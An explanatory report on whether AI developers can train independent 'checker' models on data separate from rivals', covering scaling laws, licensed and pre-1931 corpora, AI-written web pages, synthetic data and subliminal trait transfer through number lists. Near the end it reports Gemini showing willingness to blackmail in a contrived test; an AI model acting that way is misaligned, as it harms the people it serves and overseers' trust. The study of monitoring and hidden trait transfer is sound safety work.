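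Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more. The Chinchilla law cannot represent this, because it adds separate terms for the loss from limited data and the loss from limited size. The example's penalty of 0.02 could therefore be too low for a model with a trillion parameters. However, the effect should be much weaker in the example, where the model has one parameter for every six tokens, than in Xu and colleagues' largest model, which had up to 14 parameters for every distinct token.

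Developers can also fill the gap with code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code and saw no drop in its scores on 19 language tasks. This would help a developer that was short of prose but had plenty of code, though it would help less if the code were divided too.

### The cost of missing kinds of text

Scaling laws are almost no help in estimating how much capability a model would lose by training on a restricted corpus. Researchers measure loss on text similar to the training text, so a model that had never read a medical paper could still have an excellent loss if the test contained no medicine. For this reason, Muennighoff and colleagues switched from loss to task scores when they compared different mixtures of text.

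The best evidence comes from models trained on openly licensed and out-of-copyright text. Such corpora leave out most newspapers, recent books and personal websites. Their sources resemble those a developer might have after dividing its data by licence.

*The Common Pile v0.1* presents two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, trained on a filtered version of its collection. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The paper compares each with models of the same size trained on the same amount of mostly unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2.

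The Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat all its main rivals on more than half of the tests. It did well on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and especially coding. It did worse on HellaSwag, which tests predicting what would plausibly happen next in an everyday situation, and PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do practical things with ordinary objects. The model trained on 2 trillion tokens was also competitive, although the team trained it by going through the same mixture about twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources.

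Most of those rivals came out in 2023, when developers were less skilled at filtering web text, so matching them was easier than matching a model trained on today's best web data. In a more controlled experiment, the team trained several models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection, and kept everything else the same. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages, did best on most tests. The model trained on Comma's data did best on MMLU and ARC but significantly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and a test of common sense.

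These results match the contents of the corpus. Open licences are common for research papers, government documents and code, so Comma's data has plenty of them. The team cites research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which their collection mostly lacks. How much a restricted corpus weakens a checker therefore depends on what it has to check. Comma's gaps might matter little for scientific papers or code, but a lot for travel plans or advice on home repairs.

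Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) used a looser standard in *MixtureVitae*. Their 211 billion tokens include openly licensed text, but also government websites and other pages they judged to carry little legal risk. They added many instructions, exercises and worked solutions, much of this material written by other models. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from this and other collections, again varying only the collection.

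The MixtureVitae model had a higher average score on ten general tests than models trained on other openly licensed collections, including Comma's data. It came close to the model trained on DCLM, a strong collection of web pages, but scored below the one trained on NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-HQ. Like Comma, it scored below the web-trained models on HellaSwag and PIQA.

Its scores were much more unusual on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of tasks that involve writing short Python programs. SmolLM2 is a separate model of the same size with far more training.

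| Training data | Tokens read | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 0.3 trillion | 53% | 38% |
| Comma's data | 0.3 trillion | 6% | 22% |
| DCLM | 0.3 trillion | 2% | 1% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 0.3 trillion | 3% | 0% |
| SmolLM2's data | 11 trillion | 31% | 35% |

The exercises account for nearly all of this lead in mathematics. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, removing the instructions and mathematics cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores held up after they removed test questions that overlapped with the training data, so the model had not just memorised the answers. But unlike the models trained on web pages, it was trained on exercises that included GSM8K's own training problems, which have the same style as the test problems.

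Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows that a fairly small amount of well-chosen text can matter more for some skills than trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages. A developer with a restricted corpus might recover much of the model's lost ability in mathematics and code by adding exercises. If rivals' models wrote those exercises, though, the model would lose some of its independence.

**Distance from the frontier.** By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took more than 100 times as much computing as the longer Comma run and about 3,000 times as much as the MixtureVitae run. The capability lost by restricting the corpus could grow with scale. A larger model could learn rare facts that appear only in the missing text, whereas a model that can learn only a little wouldn't benefit from most of the web.

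The Comma team included Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for reference, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 to 36 times as many as Comma. Qwen3 beat Comma on most tests, but the difference in the amount of training text means the comparison cannot show how much of its lead came from the kind of text.

Neither Comma nor MixtureVitae is evidence about independence, because their text also appears in other developers' corpora. The Common Pile, Comma's corpus, includes Wikipedia, research papers, public code, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and pages from Common Crawl. MixtureVitae takes some of its web text from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, and other models wrote many of its exercises. If a company used either model to check the work of a rival's model, the checker would have been trained on much less text, most of it also in the rival model's training data. The two models show only roughly how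 much capability a model loses when its developer gives up most of the web.

### Extra computing and months of delay

A developer could compensate for a smaller corpus by training a larger model. In the example, the model trained on a single pass through 6 trillion tokens would need about 15 trillion parameters to match the loss of the 1-trillion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion. Training it would take about three times as much compute, because it has 15 times as many parameters but is trained on a fifth as many tokens. Running it for each check would also cost about 15 times as much.

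Even that may be optimistic. A model with 15 trillion parameters would have only 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with slightly lower ratios because their losses were much higher than the formula predicts.

If Muennighoff and colleagues are right about repetition, making five passes would take far less computing than making one pass with a 15-trillion-parameter model. The model would need only about 9% more parameters and computing to match the original loss, or about 40% more if very large models also waste some of their parameters. If Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula is right, a larger model would overfit more on repeated text, and the developer would have to go back to one pass with 15 trillion parameters.

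These amounts of computing can be turned into time. Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that the computing spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year. A developer whose budget grew at that rate would need the following time to afford the extra computing:

| How the developer makes up the loss | Extra computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes, if only repeated text loses value | 9% | About 3 weeks |
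| Five passes, if excess parameters lose value too | 40% | About 3 months |
| One pass and a much larger model | 200% | About 9 months |

Better training methods would shorten these delays, since they reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. But rivals would improve at the same time, so the developer would probably stay behind them by about the same margin.

A less ambitious checker might not need more text. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula puts the lowest loss for a given amount of computing at about 20 tokens per parameter, so 6 trillion tokens would suit a model with about 300 billion parameters. Many developers use far more text per parameter because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A company that used its checker only on important work could train a larger model on less text and accept the higher running cost.

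Nobody can convert the effect of missing kinds of text into months in the same way. With more computing, Comma could learn more from research papers and public code, but it would not learn what people write only in blogs. A checker could look up some of what it lacks, but that would make it somewhat less independent. A developer would do better to decide which subjects the checker is meant to check before dividing the corpus, and then keep enough text on those subjects for it.

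## What do models trained only on old text show?

Models trained only on old text are the closest existing examples of language models with truly different data. The largest of them handles basic language and arithmetic about as well as a web-trained model of the same size, but has much less factual knowledge, even of the period its training text comes from. Nobody appears to have published a count of the mistakes such a model shares with a web-trained one, so the evidence so far shows more about the drawbacks of separate data than about its benefits.

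### talkie and its web-trained twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published before it are out of copyright in the United States.

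They also trained a twin model with the same architecture and amount of compute on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. The two models differ in little except their training text, so any difference in their behavior probably comes from that text.

On tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, talkie performed about as well as its twin. It did worse on tests of knowledge, partly because text published before 1931 doesn't cover later events such as the Second World War. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the gap roughly halved. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain why talkie does worse on some tests.

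Levine and colleagues tested vintage models on programming, a subject missing from their training text. They used HumanEval, a set of small tasks in Python, a language created decades after talkie's text ends. They gave several pairs of vintage and modern models a few Python functions as examples, then counted the tasks each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models solved far fewer, though they improved slowly with more training compute.

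The vintage models' correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one task, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copied the example and varied it slightly could also have made that change within 100 attempts. Either way, talkie would be no use for reviewing code, even if its judgement were highly independent.

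### What scanning costs

Digital publishing didn't exist in 1930, so every word in talkie's corpus comes from a scan of a printed page. The usual way to turn scans into text is optical character recognition (OCR) software, which identifies each printed letter but often fails on old type and complicated layouts. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software read "Emerald City" as "Emerald Cit4" and turned whole lines into strings of symbols.

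Levine and colleagues measured the damage from OCR errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Averaged over 63 tests, models trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also describe these figures as the performance reached with a given amount of computing, so it isn't clear how to convert them into tokens. If a corrected token is worth 0.7 of a clean one, 260 billion corrected tokens would be worth about 180 billion clean ones.

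Newer systems that use AI models to read the page are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page. The team is therefore building its own OCR system for old text. Any developer using scanned books to get text that rivals lack would have the same problem, because ordinary OCR would waste much of the text and a modern model might add things it had learned from the web.

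Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mostly discarded bad scans. Nearly 98% of their corpus comes from the Harvard library books that Institutional Books 1.0 made public. They kept only books with high OCR quality scores and limited the corpus to English text from 1700 to 1913. These filters left about 53 billion of the collection's 242 billion tokens, though the two counts come from different tokenizers.

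### TypewriterLM and the wording of tests

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on this corpus and some parliamentary debates, court records and scientific papers. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for 2.59 passes over 54 billion tokens. The table compares it with talkie and with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model from Alibaba, on two sets of school science questions and on HellaSwag, the test of what would plausibly happen next. Guessing would score about 25%.

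| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 0.14 trillion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 0.26 trillion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | About 36 trillion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of old text, because the models differ so much in training. By the usual estimate, talkie used more than three times as much training compute as TypewriterLM, and Qwen3-4B used about 140 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019, may be a fairer comparison. It has only 1.55 billion parameters, yet it scored 48.8% on HellaSwag, about the same as talkie and well above TypewriterLM. On the harder science questions, the scores of TypewriterLM and GPT-2 XL did not differ significantly.

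HellaSwag's authors built it from modern web text, which puts vintage models at a disadvantage even when the subject is timeless. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters:

1. They removed questions that need knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 about activities such as cooking, fishing and looking after animals.
2. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. This gave 2,048 rewritten questions.
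3. They ran both versions on vintage and modern models.

| Model | Trained on | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern text | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern text | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | Text before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | Text to 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Text to 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The old wording lowered both modern models' scores, raised those of two vintage models and barely changed that of the third, talkie. Qwen3-4B was trained with about 40 times as much computing as talkie, yet its lead shrank from 15 percentage points to less than 2. Much of what looks like missing ability in vintage models may therefore be unfamiliarity with modern prose.

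The experiment is also weak evidence that separate data changes which questions a model fails, since the same rewriting made the test harder for one group of models and easier for another. The evidence is weak because Luo and colleagues report only total scores, not which questions each model got wrong, and because Claude may also have changed the difficulty of some questions while rewriting them. A checker for today's models would also have to read modern prose, where the vintage models are weakest.

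Some of TypewriterLM's mistakes are unlike those of a modern model. When Luo and colleagues asked it to define words whose meanings changed during the Industrial Revolution, it described a wheel as "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive" and a coach as standing on two wheels. A modern checker would easily catch both errors. It is harder to know whether a vintage model would catch errors that modern models share.

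To do that, it would need to have learned the relevant facts. Luo and colleagues took historical events from Wikipedia's timelines, kept those that one of Google's small Gemini models could date and describe, and asked the vintage models about them. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further detail for 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff. TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% at best. The selection favours modern models, because it leaves out events that Gemini got wrong, and some events may have attracted little notice until later writers made them famous. Even so, a checker that can date and describe only a third of such events would miss most factual errors about them.

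### Questions taken from old books

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) seem to have made the only outside comparison of talkie with its twin, in *Chronologic*. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897 or a Theosophical magazine from 1903, and nearly all the correct answers come from the texts.

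For models whose internal probabilities are available, Underwood and colleagues counted the most probable option among the real answer and several wrong ones as the model's choice. The table shows how often each model chose correctly. The last column is for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B after further training on 119 old books.

| Type of question | talkie | Web-trained twin | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B with old books |
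|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Writing in a given voice | 24.9% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% | 37.0% | 34.4% |

talkie beat its twin on every type of question here, while the twin did better on average on the standard modern tests, so neither is better at everything.

However, style explains much of talkie's lead. Many of the answers are long, and a modern model may give a correct answer a low probability because its wording is old-fashioned. The 119 old books contained only 14.6 million tokens, far too few to teach a model much about the nineteenth century. Yet training on them raised Qwen's score on missing text from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's, while its score on knowledge and reasoning fell slightly.

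The knowledge questions depend less on style because many have short answers, and talkie led its twin on them by about 10 points. But more than a quarter of them are about something people could not have known at the time, so the correct response is that there is not enough information. One, written from the perspective of a 1924 textbook, is about a type of radio antenna that did not exist until the 1940s. Lacking information about later events helps on such questions. talkie may also have trained on some of the source texts, since Underwood and colleagues drew many of them from the Harvard collection, and Levine and colleagues say they built on the work of the group that released that collection.

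Underwood and colleagues also had models write their own answers, which other models then judged. Recent frontier models did far better than talkie. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on knowledge and reasoning and 93.0% on missing text, while the chat version of talkie scored 22.6% and 6.3%. talkie did score higher than the older GPT-4o at writing in a given voice (32.9% to 26.0%), but Underwood and colleagues treat gaps of less than 11 points on these questions as inconclusive.

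A frontier model is a better guide to the nineteenth century than a model trained almost entirely on text from that period. Much of this gap comes from the difference in scale, and talkie's limited post-training probably adds to it. The gap means that a vintage model of talkie's size could rarely correct a frontier model, even on subjects its corpus covers well.

Frontier models may also have trained on some of the same old books. Underwood and colleagues tested this by removing obscure names from 60 passages in 16 of their source books and prompting four web-trained models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. That makes heavy memorisation unlikely, but a model can train on a book once without memorising the names in it. Many famous old books are freely available on the web, so a corpus of old text would be fully separate only if other developers removed those books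 from their training data.

Small models trained on old text can still beat larger modern ones at predicting it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918. The smallest, with 47 million parameters, predicted unseen old Polish text better than Bielik, a modern Polish model with 1.5 billion parameters. Old spelling and scanning errors may account for some of this advantage, as with the English tests. Bielik is Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with further training in Polish, so much of its training text is the same as Qwen's.

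### How later facts leaked in

Anyone can ask a vintage model about events after its stated cutoff date to test whether its data stops there. Both talkie and TypewriterLM failed this test.

Levine and colleagues used a program to search talkie's corpus for documents containing anachronistic phrases, and removed those it found. But when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say that such facts can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that modern editors added to old books.

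TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues searched their corpus and found a likely source for each. The library catalogue gives a book's year of printing, but for a journal or annual report it may give the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so the date filter accepted a volume that discusses the new Czechoslovak republic. The journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789, so the filter also accepted a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act.

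Luo and colleagues also removed traces of the libraries and websites that supplied the scans, such as ownership stamps, donors' names and web addresses. Such traces can be hard to remove completely. They note that a smaller model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

The date limits mostly hold. Luo and colleagues measured how well talkie's base version predicted descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte, where a higher number means worse prediction. The average was 1.138 for events before talkie's cutoff and 1.605 for later ones. When the researchers asked vintage models directly about later events, none showed real knowledge of more than 0.9% of them.

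That low figure does not show how much later text is in the corpora, because the models also failed to recall many events from before their cutoffs. By the same lenient standard, talkie's chat version recalled about 53% of those earlier events, and TypewriterLM recalled about 20%. A model can learn from a modern document without being able to answer a question about it. Luo and colleagues add that modern values could also leak in, and would be harder to detect than modern facts.

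Larger models may reveal more leaks. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier talkie with 7 billion parameters had learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and that the version with 13 billion has also learned about the war and its aftermath. The corpus may have changed between versions, but larger models generally learn rare facts better. A frontier model could therefore learn about later events from a few stray volumes that make no difference to a small model.

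These leaks are a reason to be cautious about claims that two modern corpora are disjoint. A date is about the easiest boundary to check, because a leaked fact is obviously out of place, yet two careful teams still missed leaks. If two modern corpora contained the same web page, nothing in either model's output would reveal it. Developers who divided text by publisher, language or website would also depend on labels, which could be wrong in the same way as the library's dates.

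Finding the source of a leak also requires access to the corpus. Luo and colleagues released theirs, so outsiders can search it. Levine and colleagues released their models in April 2026 without the training text. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, hoped at the time that they would publish it later. Without the text, outsiders can show that later information leaked into talkie, but they cannot find the document it came from.

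How much the leaks matter depends on the purpose of the separation. A few hundred stray volumes among hundreds of thousands would probably barely change how often two models make the same mistakes. But they would break a guarantee that no bad document could mislead both models, because one of those volumes might contain an error.

### A larger vintage model

Levine and colleagues planned to follow talkie with a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it in summer 2026. There is no sign that they have done so. In mid-September, their announcement page still gave summer as the target.

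They also estimate that they could expand their corpus to well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and that this would be enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022. At talkie's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters, which would take about 15 times as much computing to train as talkie did. Training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took about 30 times as much computing as that 50-billion-parameter model would.

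Repeating the text and using better scans would each help somewhat. Levine and colleagues also want to add other languages, which would bring in more text and a wider range of views. But the supply of old text grows slowly, since only one year's publications come out of copyright in the United States each January. A vintage model as capable as the 2022 ChatGPT would be a much better research tool than talkie, but it would still be about four years behind the frontier.

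### The missing comparison of mistakes

No published study appears to have counted how often talkie and its twin give the same wrong answers, which is the comparison most directly relevant to disjoint training. Levine et al. and Underwood et al. report how well each model scored, but not whether the two models failed on the same questions.

We can't tell from the scores how often both models are wrong on the same question. On the knowledge and reasoning questions in *Chronologic*, talkie was wrong 56.0% of the time and its twin 65.9%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 37% of the questions, but the scores allow anything from 22% to 56%. At 22%, at least one model would be right on the other 78% of the questions, while at 56% the twin would be wrong on every question talkie got wrong and so couldn't be used to correct it.

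There also appears to be no published comparison of the two models' values or of safety-relevant behaviour, such as flattery, deception or willingness to help with harmful requests. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* comes closest to studying talkie's character. Breen raised and lowered the activity of individual neurons (small units inside the network) and recorded how talkie answered the question "Who are you?" Talkie's answers included Rebellion in person and an Egyptian who cleanses sins. But Breen was looking for strange answers and did not include the twin, so the project cannot show how talkie's training text affected its character.

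Researchers could measure the shared errors fairly cheaply, because both models are free to download. The project offers the twin specifically for controlled comparisons on its Hugging Face page, talkie-lm. Researchers would need questions that make sense in both periods, such as arithmetic, logic, grammar and older history and science, and could then apply a measure such as CAPA to the two sets of answers.

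If the models made different mistakes, the researchers would still have to find out why. talkie's text is older than its twin's, but it is also full of scanning errors and contains far more books and newspapers. Some of its unusual mistakes may come from garbled text, and that kind of independence would be useless in a checker. Some false beliefs also appear in both the old text and the modern web. For example, the story that people in Columbus's day thought the Earth was flat spread widely in the nineteenth century and is still popular, so both models could have learned it.

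## Can a developer avoid learning from its rivals' models?

A developer could exclude most of its rivals' influence, but it would have to give up a lot of recent web text and use only its own models to rewrite text, write example answers and grade answers. No one appears to have done all of this, even for a small model. Without these steps, two companies could train on separate sets of documents and still end up with models that share mistakes, because the same chatbot wrote some of the text in both sets or graded both models' answers. Some shared habits may also come from the training method, which separate data might not prevent.

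### AI-written pages on the web

In August 2026, about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The estimate covers pages that Common Crawl saved and that had at least 500 characters of main text. They reached it as follows:

1. They took all 71 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026, and sorted the websites in each into six groups by how prominently other sites link to them.
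2. They sampled websites from every group and then pages from each website, for 5.1 million pages in total.
3. They ran two detectors, which are programs that judge whether a model wrote a text. One scored every page, and the other scored only pages with English on them.
4. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Pages from before 2022 showed how often the detectors flag human writing, and texts of known origin showed how often they miss AI writing.
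5. They weighted the results to match the mix of pages in each full snapshot.

The share barely rose until early 2023, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varies a lot across the web.

| Pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
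| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites that others link to most prominently | 11.6% |
| Sites that others link to least prominently | 27.5% |

These figures count pages, including those that a model only edited, so models may have written less than 24% of the web's words. A corpus that combines many years of snapshots would also have a smaller share of AI text, because the older snapshots contain almost none. But a developer looking for text that its rivals haven't used yet would naturally turn to the newest pages, where AI text is most common.

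Dividing those pages between developers would not remove the shared influence. Visokay and colleagues did not identify which models wrote the pages, but a few companies' chatbots have most of the users. If two travel agencies both had ChatGPT describe the same temple, their pages could give the same wrong date and end up in different corpora.

### Removing AI text with detectors

A developer could run a detector over its corpus and delete every page it flags. Suppose the detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. Of 1,000 pages, 240 would have AI text. The detector would miss 24 of those and delete about 15 of the 760 human pages. AI text would then be on about 3% of the remaining pages, or about 300 million pages in a filtered corpus of 10 billion.

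Real detectors can do much worse. Binoculars, one of the two detectors Visokay and colleagues used, caught only 15.1% of the AI-generated texts in languages other than English when tested on texts of known origin, so they used it only on pages with English. At that rate, even with no false alarms, filtering would lower the AI share of non-English pages only from 17% to about 15%.

Detectors also measure only the style of a text. If someone gets a false claim from a chatbot and writes a page repeating it in their own words, even a perfect detector would classify the page as human writing. And if two developers used the same detector, they would both keep the AI-written pages it tends to miss.

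### Stopping before chatbots

A cutoff date would work better. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Common Crawl records when it saved each page, so a page from a 2021 snapshot cannot contain anything ChatGPT wrote. These crawl dates are much more reliable than the library dates that let later text into the corpora of talkie and TypewriterLM. Some people were already publishing text from older models in 2021, but far fewer than today.

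*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much performance a model loses when its training text has a cutoff date. A point-in-time model is trained only on text published up to a given date. Economists use these models to test forecasts, because an ordinary model's training text may include the outcome. Kelly and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a copy at the end of each year of data from 2013 to 2024. The table compares the 2024 copy with models whose developers set no date limit.

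| Model | Average of seven tests | PIQA (practical knowledge) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time, 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 54.4% |
| Google's Gemma 3, 1 billion | 58.5% | 74.8% | 62.0% | 72.2% |
| Google's Gemma 3, 4 billion | 69.2% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| Meta's LLaMA, 7 billion | 66.1% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 72.1% |

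Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later text lowers performance very little, and that most of the remaining gap comes from scale. Scale probably matters, since Google trained the larger Gemma model on 4 trillion tokens. But the gap on school science is very large, and the 2024 copy had learned from two years of web text published after ChatGPT's release. We therefore can't tell from its scores how much performance a developer would lose by training only on text from before chatbots.

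Their second experiment is a better test of an early cutoff. They used the models to forecast stock returns from news articles published between 2014 and May 2020. For each year's articles they used the copy saved at the end of the previous year, so every copy predated ChatGPT. Investments based on these forecasts performed about as well as those based on the final 2024 copy. Leaving out the later data therefore did no obvious harm, though this is one narrow task and stock returns are a noisy measure of a model's quality.

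A date cutoff on training data would do more harm to a checker that has to judge recent science or software. The developer could replace some of the missing recent text with pages from government and university sites, where only about 6% of pages contain AI-generated text. It would still have to divide the older web with its rivals, because a cutoff removes chatbots' writing but leaves the same human writing available to everyone.

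### Pretraining text that models rewrite

Developers also deliberately add AI-generated text, known as synthetic data, to their corpora. They usually have a model reword web pages, for example by turning a page into a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers. NVIDIA used Qwen3 with five different prompts, so one page could produce five new documents. A model probably learns more from several versions of the same facts than from several passes over the same page.

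Synthetic data can make up a large part of a corpus. Microsoft reported that 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model from 2024, was synthetic and another 15% was rewritten web text. Arcee, an American developer, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the corpus of its Trinity Large model, which it trained on 17 trillion tokens. Developers don't have to use synthetic data, though. Meta reported in 2024 that it used no text from other language models to pretrain its largest Llama 3.1 model.

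When a model rewrites a page, most of the facts come from the original, but the model determines which ones are kept and may change claims that conflict with what it has learned. Similarly, Levine and colleagues saw AI systems insert modern facts when transcribing old books. If two developers used Qwen3 to rewrite separate sets of pages, both corpora would lean towards Qwen3's version wherever a page was vague or conflicted with it. Unusual but correct claims, for which an independent checker would be most useful, could disappear from both.

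To avoid this, the developer would have to train the rewriting model on the separate corpus too. It could train a small model on the original pages, have that model rewrite them, and then train the full-sized model on both versions. The small model would still introduce mistakes, but they would come from the developer's own corpus and might differ from the mistakes rivals' models make.

The extra computing would be small. NVIDIA's rewriting model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, and training a model of that size on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1% as much computing as training DeepSeek's larger V4 model. Quality is a bigger concern, because a model trained on a sixth as much text as Qwen3 might make more mistakes in the pages it rewrites. However, rewording a page takes less knowledge than writing one from scratch.

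### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A developer might think it safe to use a rival's model for text that makes no factual claims, such as lists of numbers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that even this can pass on a model's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who studied the effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

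1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They delete every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it sometimes says "cat" far more often than before.

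The effect is much weaker when the teacher and student started as different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, which were then used to train two students. The student from the same Qwen model went on to name the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. One likely reason is that a trait corresponds to a particular pattern of activity inside a model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that such patterns carry over between two versions of the OLMo 3 model but not between different model families.

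Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) directly tested the role of the pretraining corpus in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave teacher models a favourite animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. Control students were trained on numbers from teachers with no added preference. The table shows the results for OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. The last column counts only the students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control did.

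| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Random starting point, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Corpus, but not starting point | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Separate corpora weakened the effect but did not stop it. Two companies' models would have different starting points anyway, and when starting points differed, also using a different corpus reduced the median rise only from 3.4 to 2.5 points.

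Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation that developers increasingly use in post-training. The student writes text, the teacher gives its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Teacher-student pairs that started as the same model had no consistent advantage. In a further test with larger models and other families, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the effect, which indicates that much of the preference passed through the probabilities of those names. Anyone can get a teacher's probabilities from an open-weight model, so this form of distillation may be one of the easiest ways to pick up a rival's traits by accident.

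Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust. In their experiments, it depended heavily on a setting of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the prompt included the standard instructions from its training, but in only about 13% without them. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million.

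Ordinary prose is probably a bigger risk than numbers. The post *subliminal learning across models* reports that normal-looking text passed on positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin to models from other families. This may be because a few of the examples hinted at the subject and got past the filter. A developer's own filters would probably miss some hints too.

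Commercial models can also pick up traits from the model that writes their training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, studied why removing examples of bad behaviour from post-training data often fails to remove the behaviour. They traced two of Gemini's traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the two traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

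None of these experiments tested whether a false belief about science or history can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. A model trained on a rival model's answers to real questions would learn the mistakes in those answers directly.

### Who writes and grades the answers

Developers are most tempted to borrow from rivals during post-training, because a rival's finished model can produce good example answers immediately. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its own model. DeepSeek instead distilled V4 from specialist models that it had trained itself. A developer with a separate corpus could do the same, but it would first need enough example answers from people to start training its specialists.

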